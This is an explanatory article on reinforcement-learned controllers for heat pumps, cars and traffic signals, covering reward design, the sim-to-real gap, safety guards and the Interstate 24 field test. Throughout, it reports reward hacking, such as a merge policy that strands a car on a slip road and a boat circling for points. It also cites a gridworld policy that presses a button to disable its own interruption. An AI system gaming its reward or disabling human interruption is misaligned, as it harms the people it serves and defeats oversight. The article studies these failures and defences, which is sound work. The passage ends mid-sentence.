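# Reinforcement-learned controllers in traffic signals, drones and other hardware: where the risks concentrate

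## How a learned controller is trained and connected to hardware

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries actions, a formula turns the results into a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that it picks high-scoring actions more often. A learned controller is a program trained this way to control physical equipment. Engineers have used learned controllers to run high-altitude balloons, fusion experiments, motorway speed-limit signs and home heating.

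A learned controller develops its decision rule through practice. Engineers write the score and build the setting in which the program practises, and a mistake in either one ends up in the machine's behaviour. A controller that follows hand-written rules, or that plans with a model and a scoring formula that engineers have fixed in advance, is not a learned controller, even if it is sold as "AI".

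### A heat pump as an example

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a simulated family house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating. Every 15 minutes the controller receives 27 numbers, including how far the indoor temperature is from the edges of a comfort band, the time, the last compressor setting, and forecasts of the weather and the comfort band up to 12 hours ahead. These numbers only partly describe the current condition of the house, which RL researchers call its state, because no sensor measures how much heat the walls and floor have stored.

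The controller's output is the action, here a compressor setting between 0 (off) and 1 (full power). The rule that turns the numbers into a setting is the policy. In this case it is a small neural network, in effect a long formula with about 73,000 adjustable weights. After each step the simulator returns the reward, the score that training tries to maximise:

reward = −(energy use) − w × (discomfort)

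Discomfort is the number of degrees the temperature is outside the band, and the energy term reaches 1 when the equipment draws 4 kilowatts. The designers choose the weight w. At w = 2, one degree of cold counts as much as drawing 8 kilowatts of electricity. At w = 0.02, it counts as much as drawing 80 watts, which is less than the system's fan and pump use on their own. At the lowest weights, the best-scoring policy therefore never turns on the heating, and the house averaged about seven degrees outside its band during the two-week test periods. Training had found the best policy for the reward as written, so the software was not at fault.

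Underfloor heating takes hours to warm a room, so training has to score a policy over many steps. The score is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. A low factor produces a controller that gives little weight to later effects. Liebeskind and colleagues tried factors from 0.97 to 0.999. A reward 24 hours away counts for about 5 per cent of an immediate one at 0.97 and about 91 per cent at 0.999.

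The full objective, which Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, give in a more general notation, is to find the policy π with the largest value of

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E is the average over everything that chance decides, such as the weather. The average matters for safety. A rare disaster lowers J only in proportion to its rarity, unless the designers give it a very large penalty.

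The algorithms in the Brussels study search for that policy using a second network, the critic, which predicts the discounted sum of rewards that will follow a given action in a given state. They use the rewards received to correct the critic, then shift the policy towards actions for which the critic predicts a higher sum. They also vary the actions randomly to try out alternatives.

### Fixed rules, feedback and planning

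The simplest alternative to a learned controller is a fixed rule, such as heating to 20 degrees from six in the morning. Anyone can read the rule and predict what it will do. Feedback control instead reacts to an error, the gap between target and measurement. A proportional–integral controller, the standard industrial type, sets its output from the present error plus the error accumulated over time. The version in the Brussels study used no forecasts, so it began to warm the house only after the comfort band had tightened. Half of the discomfort under this controller occurred in the two hours after such a change.

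Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the building to compute the best plan for the next 24 hours, carries out the first 15 minutes, and then computes a new plan. Engineers can write limits directly into the calculation, but the limits hold in the real building only as far as the model and the forecasts are right. In this study, each step took MPC about four seconds and the trained policy 22 millionths of a second, because RL does its searching in advance.

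*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a feedback controller, a mapping from measurements to commands. A learned policy differs from other controllers in how engineers obtain the mapping and what they can prove about it. According to the paper, model-free RL, which learns without a model of the equipment, needs little prior knowledge but a lot of data, and has no built-in guarantee of stability or of staying within limits. Other RL methods learn a model and plan with it, which makes them hard to separate from model predictive control (MPC).

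How the equipment behaves depends on the reward as well as the algorithm. At the heaviest comfort weight on Liebeskind and colleagues' main scale, model predictive control and two reinforcement-learning algorithms differed by at most 2 per cent in energy use. Replacing the weighted penalty with the strictest available version of the comfort limit raised energy use by 7 to 33 per cent, depending on the algorithm. These results come from one simulated house with perfect forecasts, but they suggest that anyone inspecting a learned controller should ask about the reward before the network.

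### Training in a simulator, then freezing the policy

Each training run in the Brussels study covered 1.2 million steps of 15 minutes, or about 34 years of heating, and took about 11 minutes with 128 simulated houses running in parallel. No real house could supply that much experience, and no family would tolerate the early part of training, when the policy's settings are close to random. Near-random control would be dangerous on a road or in a chemical plant. Da and colleagues also attribute the field's reliance on simulators to the scarcity of real data and the harm that bad actions can cause.

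Most developers then freeze the policy, so it stops learning once installed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix" and cite the best-known physical demonstrations as examples, including those on stratospheric balloons and tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines that confine hot plasma for fusion research. Freezing appeals to people responsible for equipment because it keeps the policy the same as when it passed the tests.

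A controller that stops learning at installation can become outdated, because hardware wears, seasons change, regulators revise the rules, and the controller's own actions alter the conditions it meets later. Behdin and colleagues argue that a controller should keep learning after installation wherever a usable reward signal is still available. Their two production cases are software services. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began updating its matching of drivers to passengers from live results, and earned more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Its engineers still acknowledged that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult." The programming tool Cursor retrains the model behind its code suggestions about every two hours. A bad decision in these services means a longer wait or a rejected line of code, so the cases offer little guidance on how to let a controller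 experiment on a machine that can hurt someone.

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a controller that kept learning for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. After the first day, it updated itself every 24 hours. Its estimate of the heat the house gains from sunlight drifted below zero, as if sunshine cooled the rooms. Communication and measurement failures also interrupted the run five times. Such failures matter more for a controller that keeps learning than for a frozen one. If the system records a command as carried out when it never reached the thermostat, the next update uses a false example, and the error can affect later commands as well as the one that was lost. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the thermostat's setting back before any data enters training.

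### Where simulator and reality part

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator runs on real equipment. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses the gap as the policy's result in the simulator minus its result in reality on the same measure, and groups its causes into four categories.

- The observation gap is the difference between the clean, complete readings of a simulator and the late, noisy or partial readings of real sensors.
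- The action gap appears when real equipment carries out a command late, imprecisely or in a different form from the one the simulator assumed.
- The transition gap means that the same action in the same situation has a different effect, because the simulator has the physics or people's behaviour wrong.
- The reward gap is the distance between what the simulator scores and what matters in the real setting, whether because the designers left something out or because a delayed action changes the outcome.

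The Indiana controller learned from records of the house rather than a simulator, but it still had all four kinds of mismatch. It took its temperature from a sensor in the return air duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. It planned in kilowatts but could only send temperature settings in half-degree steps. Its model accounted for the sun incorrectly. Occupants twice reported discomfort when the house was at exactly 18 degrees, the temperature they had requested for that hour, so the comfort part of the reward imposed no penalty.

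The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which developers vary simulator settings such as friction, sensor noise or lighting during training so that the policy learns to tolerate differences it will meet outside the simulator. Da and colleagues report that heavy randomisation can destabilise training, so some developers widen the range in stages. Randomisation also covers only the quantities developers thought to vary.

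### Three ways to score the wrong thing

Even with a perfect simulator, designers must still decide what to reward. The true objective is what the designers or the public want, whether or not it can be measured. Often it can't, so designers reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Reward hacking happens when a policy raises the proxy at the expense of the true objective. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early case, a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The trained program circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

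Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort bad proxies into three kinds and illustrate each with traffic.

Misweighting occurs when the proxy contains the right goals in the wrong proportions. Suppose a city wants short journeys and low emissions, and uses acceleration as the measure of emissions. If the reward puts too little weight on acceleration, the policy will shorten journeys slightly while greatly increasing emissions. The unheated house in Brussels is an extreme example of the same error. This mistake is easy to make because designers often have no principled way to set the weights. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies of heating and cooling control that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial and error.

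An ontological error replaces the goal with a different quantity. For example, congestion can mean long journeys or low average speed. The two usually occur together, but in a simulated motorway merge, a policy raised the average speed by holding a car on the slip road, which made that car's journey longer.

Errors of scope come from measuring the reward over too small an area or too short a time. A city that can't afford to monitor every road may measure speeds only on its highways. The policy can then increase its reward by pushing queues onto local streets, where the city doesn't measure speeds.

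Checking that the proxy and the true objective move together is a weak defence against reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the two had a strong positive correlation. The correlation is measured in situations the policy has produced so far, and further training takes the policy to new ones, where it may not hold.

### Between the policy and the equipment

Before connecting a learned controller to hardware, engineers can run an open-loop test, in which the controller processes live data but its commands are not carried out. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a … Variable Speed Limit Control System* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test of a system for Interstate 24 in Tennessee, run before the system began controlling the speed limit signs in March 2024. Open-loop tests expose strange outputs and bad sensor data, but they cannot show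 how drivers respond, because drivers never see the speed limits the controller chooses.

Once the controller is live, the first safeguard is often action masking, which removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. On Interstate 24, speed limits that warn of slowing traffic may drop by no more than 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next. The designers had already penalized larger drops in the reward, but Zhang and colleagues expected that some would still occur, so the mask makes them impossible.

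A safety guard is a fixed rule outside the policy that blocks or changes a command after the policy has issued it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways of changing a command. Replacement swaps an unsafe command for a safe one, and projection moves it to the nearest safe one. To prove that replacement, projection or masking works, engineers need a model of which commands are safe, and they don't have one for some equipment.

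A more elaborate guard hands over control altogether. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks the learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified controller when safety is in doubt. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design because testing before installation cannot anticipate everything. The backup must be able to keep the system safe from whatever state it takes over in. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an alarm alone does not meet this requirement. Cancelling a command may not be enough either, because a drone that cuts its motors falls. The same paper warns that the guard and the policy can fail together if both rely on the same faulty camera or map.

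Hardware interlocks, such as an emergency-stop button or a pressure switch that stops a compressor, work without the controller's software. Human operators are the last safeguard. On Interstate 24, traffic-centre software checks every proposed speed limit against the rules before posting it, and operators can lower the maximum speed for roadworks.

| Layer | Errors it can catch | Errors it lets through |
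|---|---|---|
| Action masking | Commands that break a rule known in advance | Dangers missing from the list; permitted commands based on bad data |
| Safety guard | Commands outside set limits, including odd responses to unfamiliar conditions | Poor commands inside the limits; faults in a sensor it shares with the policy |
| Hardware interlock | Dangerous pressure, speed or heat, whatever the software is doing | Harm that never reaches the trip point |
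| Human operator | Odd patterns over minutes or days; events for which the software has no input | Faults too fast for a person; losses that no display shows |

When people intervene during training, a controller may learn to prevent the intervention. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small simulated warehouse in which an interruption could stop the program short of its goal, and a button on a longer route disabled the interruption. The highest-scoring policy takes the longer route to press the button. A policy whose only output is a compressor setting could not do this, because it has no action that affects the off switch.

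Leike and colleagues also distinguish robustness problems from specification problems. In a robustness problem, the reward is right but the controller fails to achieve it, for instance because conditions have changed. In a specification problem, the reward itself differs from what people want. Guards help with robustness problems and contain the worst physical results of specification problems, but the policy still pursues the same reward within the limits they set. If a guard holds the house at 17 degrees, for example, the policy that never heats will leave it at 17 degrees even if the family wants it warmer.

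In the Indiana house, a fixed rule barred any setting below 17 degrees, and the thermostat's firmware imposed further limits. The house still averaged 18.3 degrees, although the occupants had asked for an average of 19.5, and they complained three times in the month. Mulayim and colleagues attribute the cool rooms on the coldest days to the weight given to comfort in the objective. Part of the energy saving came from keeping the house cooler. The learned controller cut energy use by 20.9 per cent after correction for the weather, but by only 8.0 per cent after correction for the indoor temperature as well.

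Engineers could raise the floor because they already measure indoor temperature, but they have no measurement for many other losses. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that existing filters for self-driving cars concentrate on local safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and do not check whether the car can still complete its journey. A car that waits indefinitely on a slip road passes every collision check. Similarly, if a city measures speeds only on its highways, a guard has no data with which to limit queues on side streets.

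## Cars: when average speed stands in for travel time

The example of the car stuck on a slip road comes from an experiment on how reward hacking changes as controllers become more capable. Pan and colleagues wrote deliberately flawed rewards, trained policies of different sizes on them, and scored each policy on both the proxy and the true objective. A larger network or longer training usually brings a policy closer to the highest score its reward allows, but when the reward is flawed, behaviour that the designers never considered can earn that score.

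### The merge experiment

The researchers used Flow, a package that links RL software to SUMO, a popular traffic simulator. In one scenario, cars on a slip road try to join a motorway. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that imitates human drivers by making each car go as fast as it can and slow down when it gets too close to the one in front. The policy drives the automated cars. It receives the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it sets each automated car's acceleration.

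The true objective was short journeys with little acceleration. In the proxy, average speed took the place of journey time.

Policies with small networks merged the automated car onto the motorway, and the cars already there slowed slightly to let it in. Policies with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Average speed went up because the motorway traffic, which greatly outnumbered the cars on the slip road, no longer had to slow down. Average journey time got worse because the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

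The change came suddenly, at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, the physics term for abrupt changes such as water freezing. This abruptness is a problem for anyone who tests a small version of a controller before building a larger one. The small version merges properly, and the tester could not predict the stop by extending the trend in its results to larger networks.

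Suppose twenty cars are driving along 3 kilometres of motorway and one more car is waiting to join. If it merges, it travels at 25 metres per second and the others at 27. If it stays on the slip road, the others travel at 30, and the waiting car's assumed travel time is 600 seconds.

| Invented example | Slip-road car merges | Slip-road car stays stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 motorway cars | 27 m/s | 30 m/s |
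| Speed of the slip-road car | 25 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed of all 21 cars | 26.9 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Travel time of each motorway car | 111.1 s | 100 s |
| Travel time of the slip-road car | 120 s | 600 s |
| Mean travel time of all 21 cars | 111.5 s | 123.8 s |

Stopping the car takes 25 metres per second off the combined speed of the 21 cars, and the faster motorway traffic adds 60. Nine cars on the motorway would be enough for the stop to raise average speed. Once the car is at a standstill, a longer wait doesn't lower average speed any further, but it keeps adding to mean travel time. If the driver waited an hour, mean travel time would rise to 267 seconds while average speed stayed at 28.6 metres per second.

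Mean travel time is a better measure, but it can also favour leaving one driver stopped on the slip road. A simulation of fixed length limits the delay it can record for that driver. If it ends at 600 seconds, 44 motorway cars would together save more time than the stopped car loses.

### Four traffic rewards and finer control

Pan and colleagues tried four flawed rewards in their traffic simulations and checked whether more capable policies did worse on the true objective.

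| Flaw in the reward | Worse on the true objective? | Sudden change in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

Two of these rewards included the right goals but weighted them wrongly, and only one of the two did harm, so knowing the type of mistake is not enough to predict the damage. The study also covered an epidemic, a video game and insulin dosing. Of its nine flawed rewards, five led to worse results on the true objective, and four of those five involved a sudden change.

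Network size is only one way to make a policy more capable, and larger networks don't always perform better. The researchers therefore ran another traffic test that kept the network the same size and varied the precision of its commands. They rounded each acceleration command to the nearest multiple of a chosen step, then made the step smaller. With finer control, the proxy score stayed roughly constant while performance on the true objective got worse. An operator who upgraded a car's actuators and monitored only the proxy would miss this decline.

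Longer training had a similar effect in the video game. The true result improved along with the proxy at first and then declined, so a designer who stopped the test early would have concluded that the reward worked.

### Detecting a bad policy from its actions

Where nobody records journey times, an operator needs another way to tell that a policy has gone wrong. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare an unknown policy with a trusted one, a fairly small network whose behaviour people have checked and found acceptable. The detector runs the unknown policy in the simulator and, every ten steps, compares that policy's likely commands with the trusted policy's likely commands in the same situation. A large difference produces a high suspicion score.

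The test set for the average-speed merge contained 23 policies. One of the researchers had labelled seven problematic and sixteen acceptable, based on their results on the true objective, and had left out ambiguous policies.

The researchers graded detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and random guessing averages 50. One detector scored 52.7 per cent on the merge, where there were seven problematic and sixteen acceptable policies. Of the 112 possible pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, it ranked 59 correctly, three more than expected from guessing.

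That detector averaged the difference between the two policies over the whole run. Another, which used a different measure of distance and was based on how widely that distance varied during the run, reached 71.4 per cent on the same merge. When the flawed reward measured speed only near the merge, the ranking reversed, with the averaging detector at 74.6 per cent and the other at 57.1. Every detector in the comparison fell below 60 per cent on at least one of the five cases. To choose a detector, an operator would first need to know what was wrong with the reward, and could then correct the reward instead.

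These were simple first attempts on small sets of policies, and better detectors may already exist or be developed later. Building a detector into the training reward is also risky, because the policy would benefit from any behaviour the detector fails to flag.

### Was average speed just a bad choice?

The merge experiment can be criticised for showing only that a bad reward gives bad results, and the data partly support this criticism. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between proxy and true objective over 30 simulated runs, once for a policy from the first 1 per cent of training and once for the policy with the best proxy score. The average-speed merge was the only case with a negative correlation. Negatively correlated pairs of objectives showed the most reward hacking, while pairs with a very high correlation showed none.

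Reward hacking also occurred when the proxy correlated positively with the true goal, and the correlation depends on who is driving. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) had the automated cars in the same traffic simulator drive like people, and compared average speed with total commute time from moment to moment. Higher speeds went with shorter commutes. A traffic engineer who studied ordinary traffic would have found average speed a sensible measure, but would have had no data on cars that stop permanently on a slip road, because human drivers hardly ever do that.

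Laidlaw and colleagues build this into a definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of doing the task, such as driving like a person. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true objective under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy does worse than the base policy on the true objective. The definition excludes rewards that were never related to the goal, but it covers the average-speed merge.

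The size of the effect on a real road would depend on how drivers make room for one another. *Highway Congestion Reduction through Reinforcement Learning Based Eulerian Headway Control* (2024) uses a simulated merge modelled on 2 kilometres of Interstate 24, with four motorway lanes and a single-lane slip road. The whole road stayed congested when the simulated drivers changed lanes too aggressively, and the right-hand lane stayed slow for a long time when they were too timid, so the developers had to tune the drivers' assertiveness to get plausible traffic. The gain from holding back a car would vary with the same setting, so the merge experiment is better evidence about how training exploits a reward than about how much delay to expect in a real city.

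### Keeping the policy close to ordinary driving

If the proxy works under ordinary driving and fails elsewhere, one remedy is to penalise the policy for going elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues change the training goal to

maximise: (proxy score) − λ × √D

where D measures how far the situations and actions that the new policy produces differ from those of the base policy. To compute D, they take each combination of situation and action, divide its frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the base policy, subtract one, and average the results over the new policy's driving. A combination that takes up 1 per cent of the base policy's time and 10 per cent of the new policy's has a ratio of ten. A car that waits on the slip road for ever spends nearly all its time in a situation that is very rare under human driving, so D becomes very large.

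The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. It should be larger when the proxy is a weaker guide to the true objective. The theory behind the method gives a minimum for the improvement over the base policy:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × D) ]

Here r is the correlation under the base policy, and each improvement is measured in standard deviations of that quantity under the base policy. For example, with invented values of r = 0.8 and a proxy improvement of 1, the true objective must improve by at least 0.5 if D is 1. If D is 4, the formula gives −0.25, which no longer guarantees any improvement. A designer needs r to use the formula, and so must measure the true objective at least once under ordinary driving.

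The method worked well in the traffic simulator. The scores below are for the true objective, in thousands, and scores closer to zero mean less commuting time.

| Policy | Score on the true objective |
|---|---|
| Trained on average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Base policy (human-like driving) | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed, best penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained directly on the true objective | −0.93 |

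Without the penalty, the result was 25 times as bad as human-like driving. Adding the penalty achieved about 84 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true objective. The penalty's strength was chosen from several by comparing their results on the true objective. A city that can't measure journey times couldn't make that comparison, and might set the penalty too weak or too strong.

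A simpler version of the penalty compares only the two policies' actions and ignores the situations those actions lead to. It scored −1.29 in traffic, almost as good as the full version, but did not improve on the base policy in two of the other simulations. Over a long run, small differences in action can add up and leave the system in a very different state, which a penalty on actions alone barely reflects.

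A strong penalty for departing from human driving would discourage the stop on the slip road, but it would also discourage useful things that people rarely do, such as leaving a long gap to absorb a wave of braking. Some of the benefits engineers want from automated cars depend on driving in such ways.

### What published self-driving rewards would tolerate

A reward for a self-driving car should cover more than travel time. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list eight things it should cover, including collisions, obeying the law, passenger comfort, fuel, wear on the vehicle and effects on people outside it. They then examine the rewards in 19 research papers that used RL for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues.

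They studied ten of the papers in detail and usually had to write to the researchers for missing information. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. Without these details, a reader can't work out what the policy was trained to do.

One check compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would choose the parked car. Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for both trips under nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher score.

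The remaining two rewards score a parked car above one that is certain to crash, but such a reward can still favour driving that leads to frequent crashes. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated a break-even point for each reward, the number of kilometres per crash at which driving and staying parked score the same. A hypothetical reward might give one point per kilometre, subtract 20 points for a crash, and give a parked car nothing. A policy that crashes once every 20 kilometres would then break even, and one that crashes once every 21 kilometres would score better than never driving. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the designers would have to set the penalty at a million points.

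For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by taking the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group and multiplying it by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

The comparison is rough. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation also adds up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted future rewards during training. And a break-even point measures how much crashing is acceptable under a reward, not how often the trained cars crashed. Even so, a 2,000-fold gap is too large to come from an imprecise estimate of teenage drinking and driving.

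Designers have a practical reason to use small crash penalties. A policy crashes often early in training, and if the penalty for each crash is large, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. If the designer never raises the penalty, it will be too small to discourage driving as poor as a beginner's.

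Thirteen of the 19 papers also used reward shaping, which here means rewarding particular ways of driving instead of results. Their rewards encouraged cars to keep to the middle of the lane, overtake, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. These are usually reasonable ways to drive, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian or driver who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the car kept returning to the middle of the track, even where another line would have been better, because its reward favored that position.

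Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in these papers like the one that had a boat circling in a lagoon. They suggest that trial and error explains this. All eight research teams that described their design process had watched the trained car, adjusted the reward, and repeated this until they liked the result. The process removes failures that people notice in testing, but it can also fit the reward closely to the test conditions, with unknown effects when the car drives somewhere else or trains for longer. In the merge experiment, for example, a designer who tuned the reward with a small network would have seen nothing to correct.

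A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found similar weaknesses. It sorts the rewards in the driving literature into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules, and reports that researchers often define these categories poorly and without a common standard. It also criticises how designers combine conflicting goals and their use of rewards that don't depend on the driving context.

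Both reviews cover published research. A robotaxi service's crash record can't confirm or refute their findings unless the company has disclosed that it trained its driving policy with RL.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The main road test of learned car controllers aimed to smooth stop-and-go traffic, a narrower goal than self-driving. In dense traffic, one driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards along the road. The repeated braking and accelerating wastes fuel. A car that leaves a longer gap and keeps a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave, which helps the drivers behind it.

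Engineers don't need RL to reduce such waves. Researchers in Arizona did it on a circular track in 2016 with partly automated cars and specially designed algorithms, and *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) covers a hand-designed controller on Interstate 24 near Nashville. A team at Berkeley reproduced the Arizona result with RL, using Flow, the software from the merge experiment.

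In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) calls it the largest field test of traffic-smoothing automated vehicles up to 2023. The test ran for five days with more than 150 trained drivers. The team tried controllers based on mathematical models as well as AI, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023).

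*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account. In the final configuration, 97 of the 100 cars ran a learned controller. A central program, the Speed Planner, sent each car a target speed based on live reports from the cars and on commercial traffic data that was about three minutes old. The planner mostly used conventional smoothing, with an added component labelled "RL buffer".

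The team chose the learned controller after comparing twelve candidates in simulation: one simple set of hand-written rules, six versions of a formula-based controller and five learned ones. The simulations covered stop-and-go waves, a bottleneck and free-flowing traffic. The team compared fuel economy, the number of cars getting through, and overall speed. The last two were not in the learned controller's reward, so the comparison could reveal a policy that saved fuel by slowing traffic.

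The policy adjusted the car's adaptive cruise control, the factory system that keeps a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, but did not directly control the accelerator or brakes. A small computer imitated presses of the steering-wheel buttons to change the maximum speed and choose one of three following gaps, from about 1.2 to 2.0 seconds. The policy received only five inputs: the car's speed, the target speed, the two current cruise-control settings, and whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres ahead, but not the distance to it.

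In training, the reward at each step was

reward = 1 − c₁ × (acceleration)² − c₂ × (speed − target speed)² − c₃ × (average fuel use) − c₄ × (1 if the gap is too short or too long, otherwise 0)

where the designers chose the weights c₁ to c₄. Journey time does not appear. The target speed partly stands in for it, so the policy depends on the planner to know how fast traffic ought to move.

A car can score very well on a reward for low fuel use and gentle acceleration by standing still. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which covers a related controller for the same road. To prevent it, they penalised very long or very short gaps to the car ahead and added a smaller penalty that grows with the following time. They also added safety guards. One makes the car accelerate if the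 gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds, whichever is longer. Another makes it brake hard if a cautious estimate puts a collision six seconds away or less.

Closing the loophole did not remove the trade-off between saving fuel and letting traffic through. Lichtlé and colleagues tested the controller in simulated traffic behind six recorded drives, with lane changes and 4 per cent of the cars automated. Average fuel economy improved by 6 to 15 per cent. The largest gain came on the drive with the most stop-and-go traffic, where 5 per cent fewer cars got through. Allowing longer gaps saved more energy but usually let fewer cars through. The gains also depend on the simulated human drivers, whom the researchers set up so that traffic waves would grow at speeds below 18 metres per second.

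On the real road, a safety guard kept every speed setting between 20 and 73 miles per hour (the legal limit was 70) and no more than 15 miles per hour below or 5 above the car's recent average speed. The factory system could still stop the car behind another vehicle, but the policy could not park it on an open road, as the policy in the merge experiment had done. The driver could also take over. If someone switched the controller on away from the motorway, the car reverted to ordinary cruise control.

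The guard worked on one car at a time, so people had to think about the effects of a hundred cars together. The team first planned to send all the cars round a single loop. They realised this would probably cause a queue at one exit that might spill back onto the motorway, so they split the cars between two routes.

The team used 276 roadside cameras to record the movements of every vehicle on about four miles of the road, and used a model to estimate fuel use from each vehicle's speed and acceleration. The controllers were active 38 per cent of the time on 16 November and 78 per cent on 17 November. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to drivers becoming more comfortable with the system and to more reliable delivery of traffic information to the cars.

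The researchers did not expect so few cars to remove every wave, and the waves are still visible in the data. Their evidence for a benefit consists of individual episodes. Around 8:25 on 16 November, traffic used a lot of fuel between the 5.0 and 6.5 kilometre points while all the controllers there were off. The next day, with more controllers active, no similarly large patch of high fuel use appeared. In another episode, two cars with active controllers weakened a wave, which grew again as four cars with inactive controllers drove through it. Several cars with active controllers then weakened it again.

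These episodes fit the theory, but they may have other explanations. The road climbs between the 5 and 6 kilometre points, and Lee and colleagues report higher fuel use on that hill on both days. Traffic also varies from one morning to the next. Drivers may have turned the controllers off because traffic was already bad.

brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post by the Berkeley researchers, makes a larger claim, that energy savings around the controlled cars were 15 to 20 per cent. This is similar to the best simulated results but covers only the traffic near those cars. In the merge experiment, a reward that measured speed only near the merge led to worse results for traffic as a whole. A full account of the Interstate 24 test would therefore have to include the travel time and fuel use of drivers further back and those waiting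 to join.

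## Traffic signals at city intersections

A traffic signal gives conflicting streams of traffic turns to move. A phase is a set of movements, such as both directions of the main road, that get a green light at the same time. Every second of green for one phase is a second of red for the others, so a bad reward for a signal mostly causes harm by making someone wait. In the merge experiment, that was a car on a slip road, but at an intersection it can be a driver on a side street, a bus or a person trying to cross.

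### Timetables, detectors and adaptive systems

Fixed-time signals follow a timetable. Engineers calculate the length of each green from past traffic counts and store separate plans for different hours and days of the week. The signal runs the scheduled plan even when traffic is unusual.

Vehicle-actuated signals use detectors, such as cameras or wire loops under the road, to follow simple rules. A green light continues while cars keep arriving, up to a maximum time, and ends early when no more arrive. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) describe actuated control as the prevailing practice. They point out that RL studies often compare their controllers mainly with fixed-time signals, which makes the gains look larger than a city with detectors could expect.

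Adaptive systems adjust signal timings continuously and can coordinate several intersections. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the two best-known products, neither of which is a learned controller. SCOOT optimises the timings using equations for traffic flow, and SCATS follows rules to pick from a library of timing plans.

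A learned signal replaces the rules or equations with a policy that has practised in a traffic simulator.

### One learned signal, step by step

Kwesiga and colleagues trained a policy for a hypothetical intersection. In each direction, the main street has two through lanes and a left-turn lane, and the cross street has one through lane and a left-turn lane. The policy receives the number of vehicles in each of the ten lanes and how long each of the eight movements has had a green light, with zero for movements at red. The researchers assume that cameras or internet-connected vehicles supply the counts.

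The policy chooses the next phase from eight options, which are the safe pairs that can be formed from eight movements (four through, four left-turn). Some options are unavailable at any given moment, for instance because the current green has not reached its minimum length. The software masks these by giving them a large negative score, so the policy almost never chooses them. The policy makes a new choice only when the phase can change, so the time between decisions varies.

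The reward is based on delay, the difference between a vehicle's actual travel time and the time it would have needed on an empty road:

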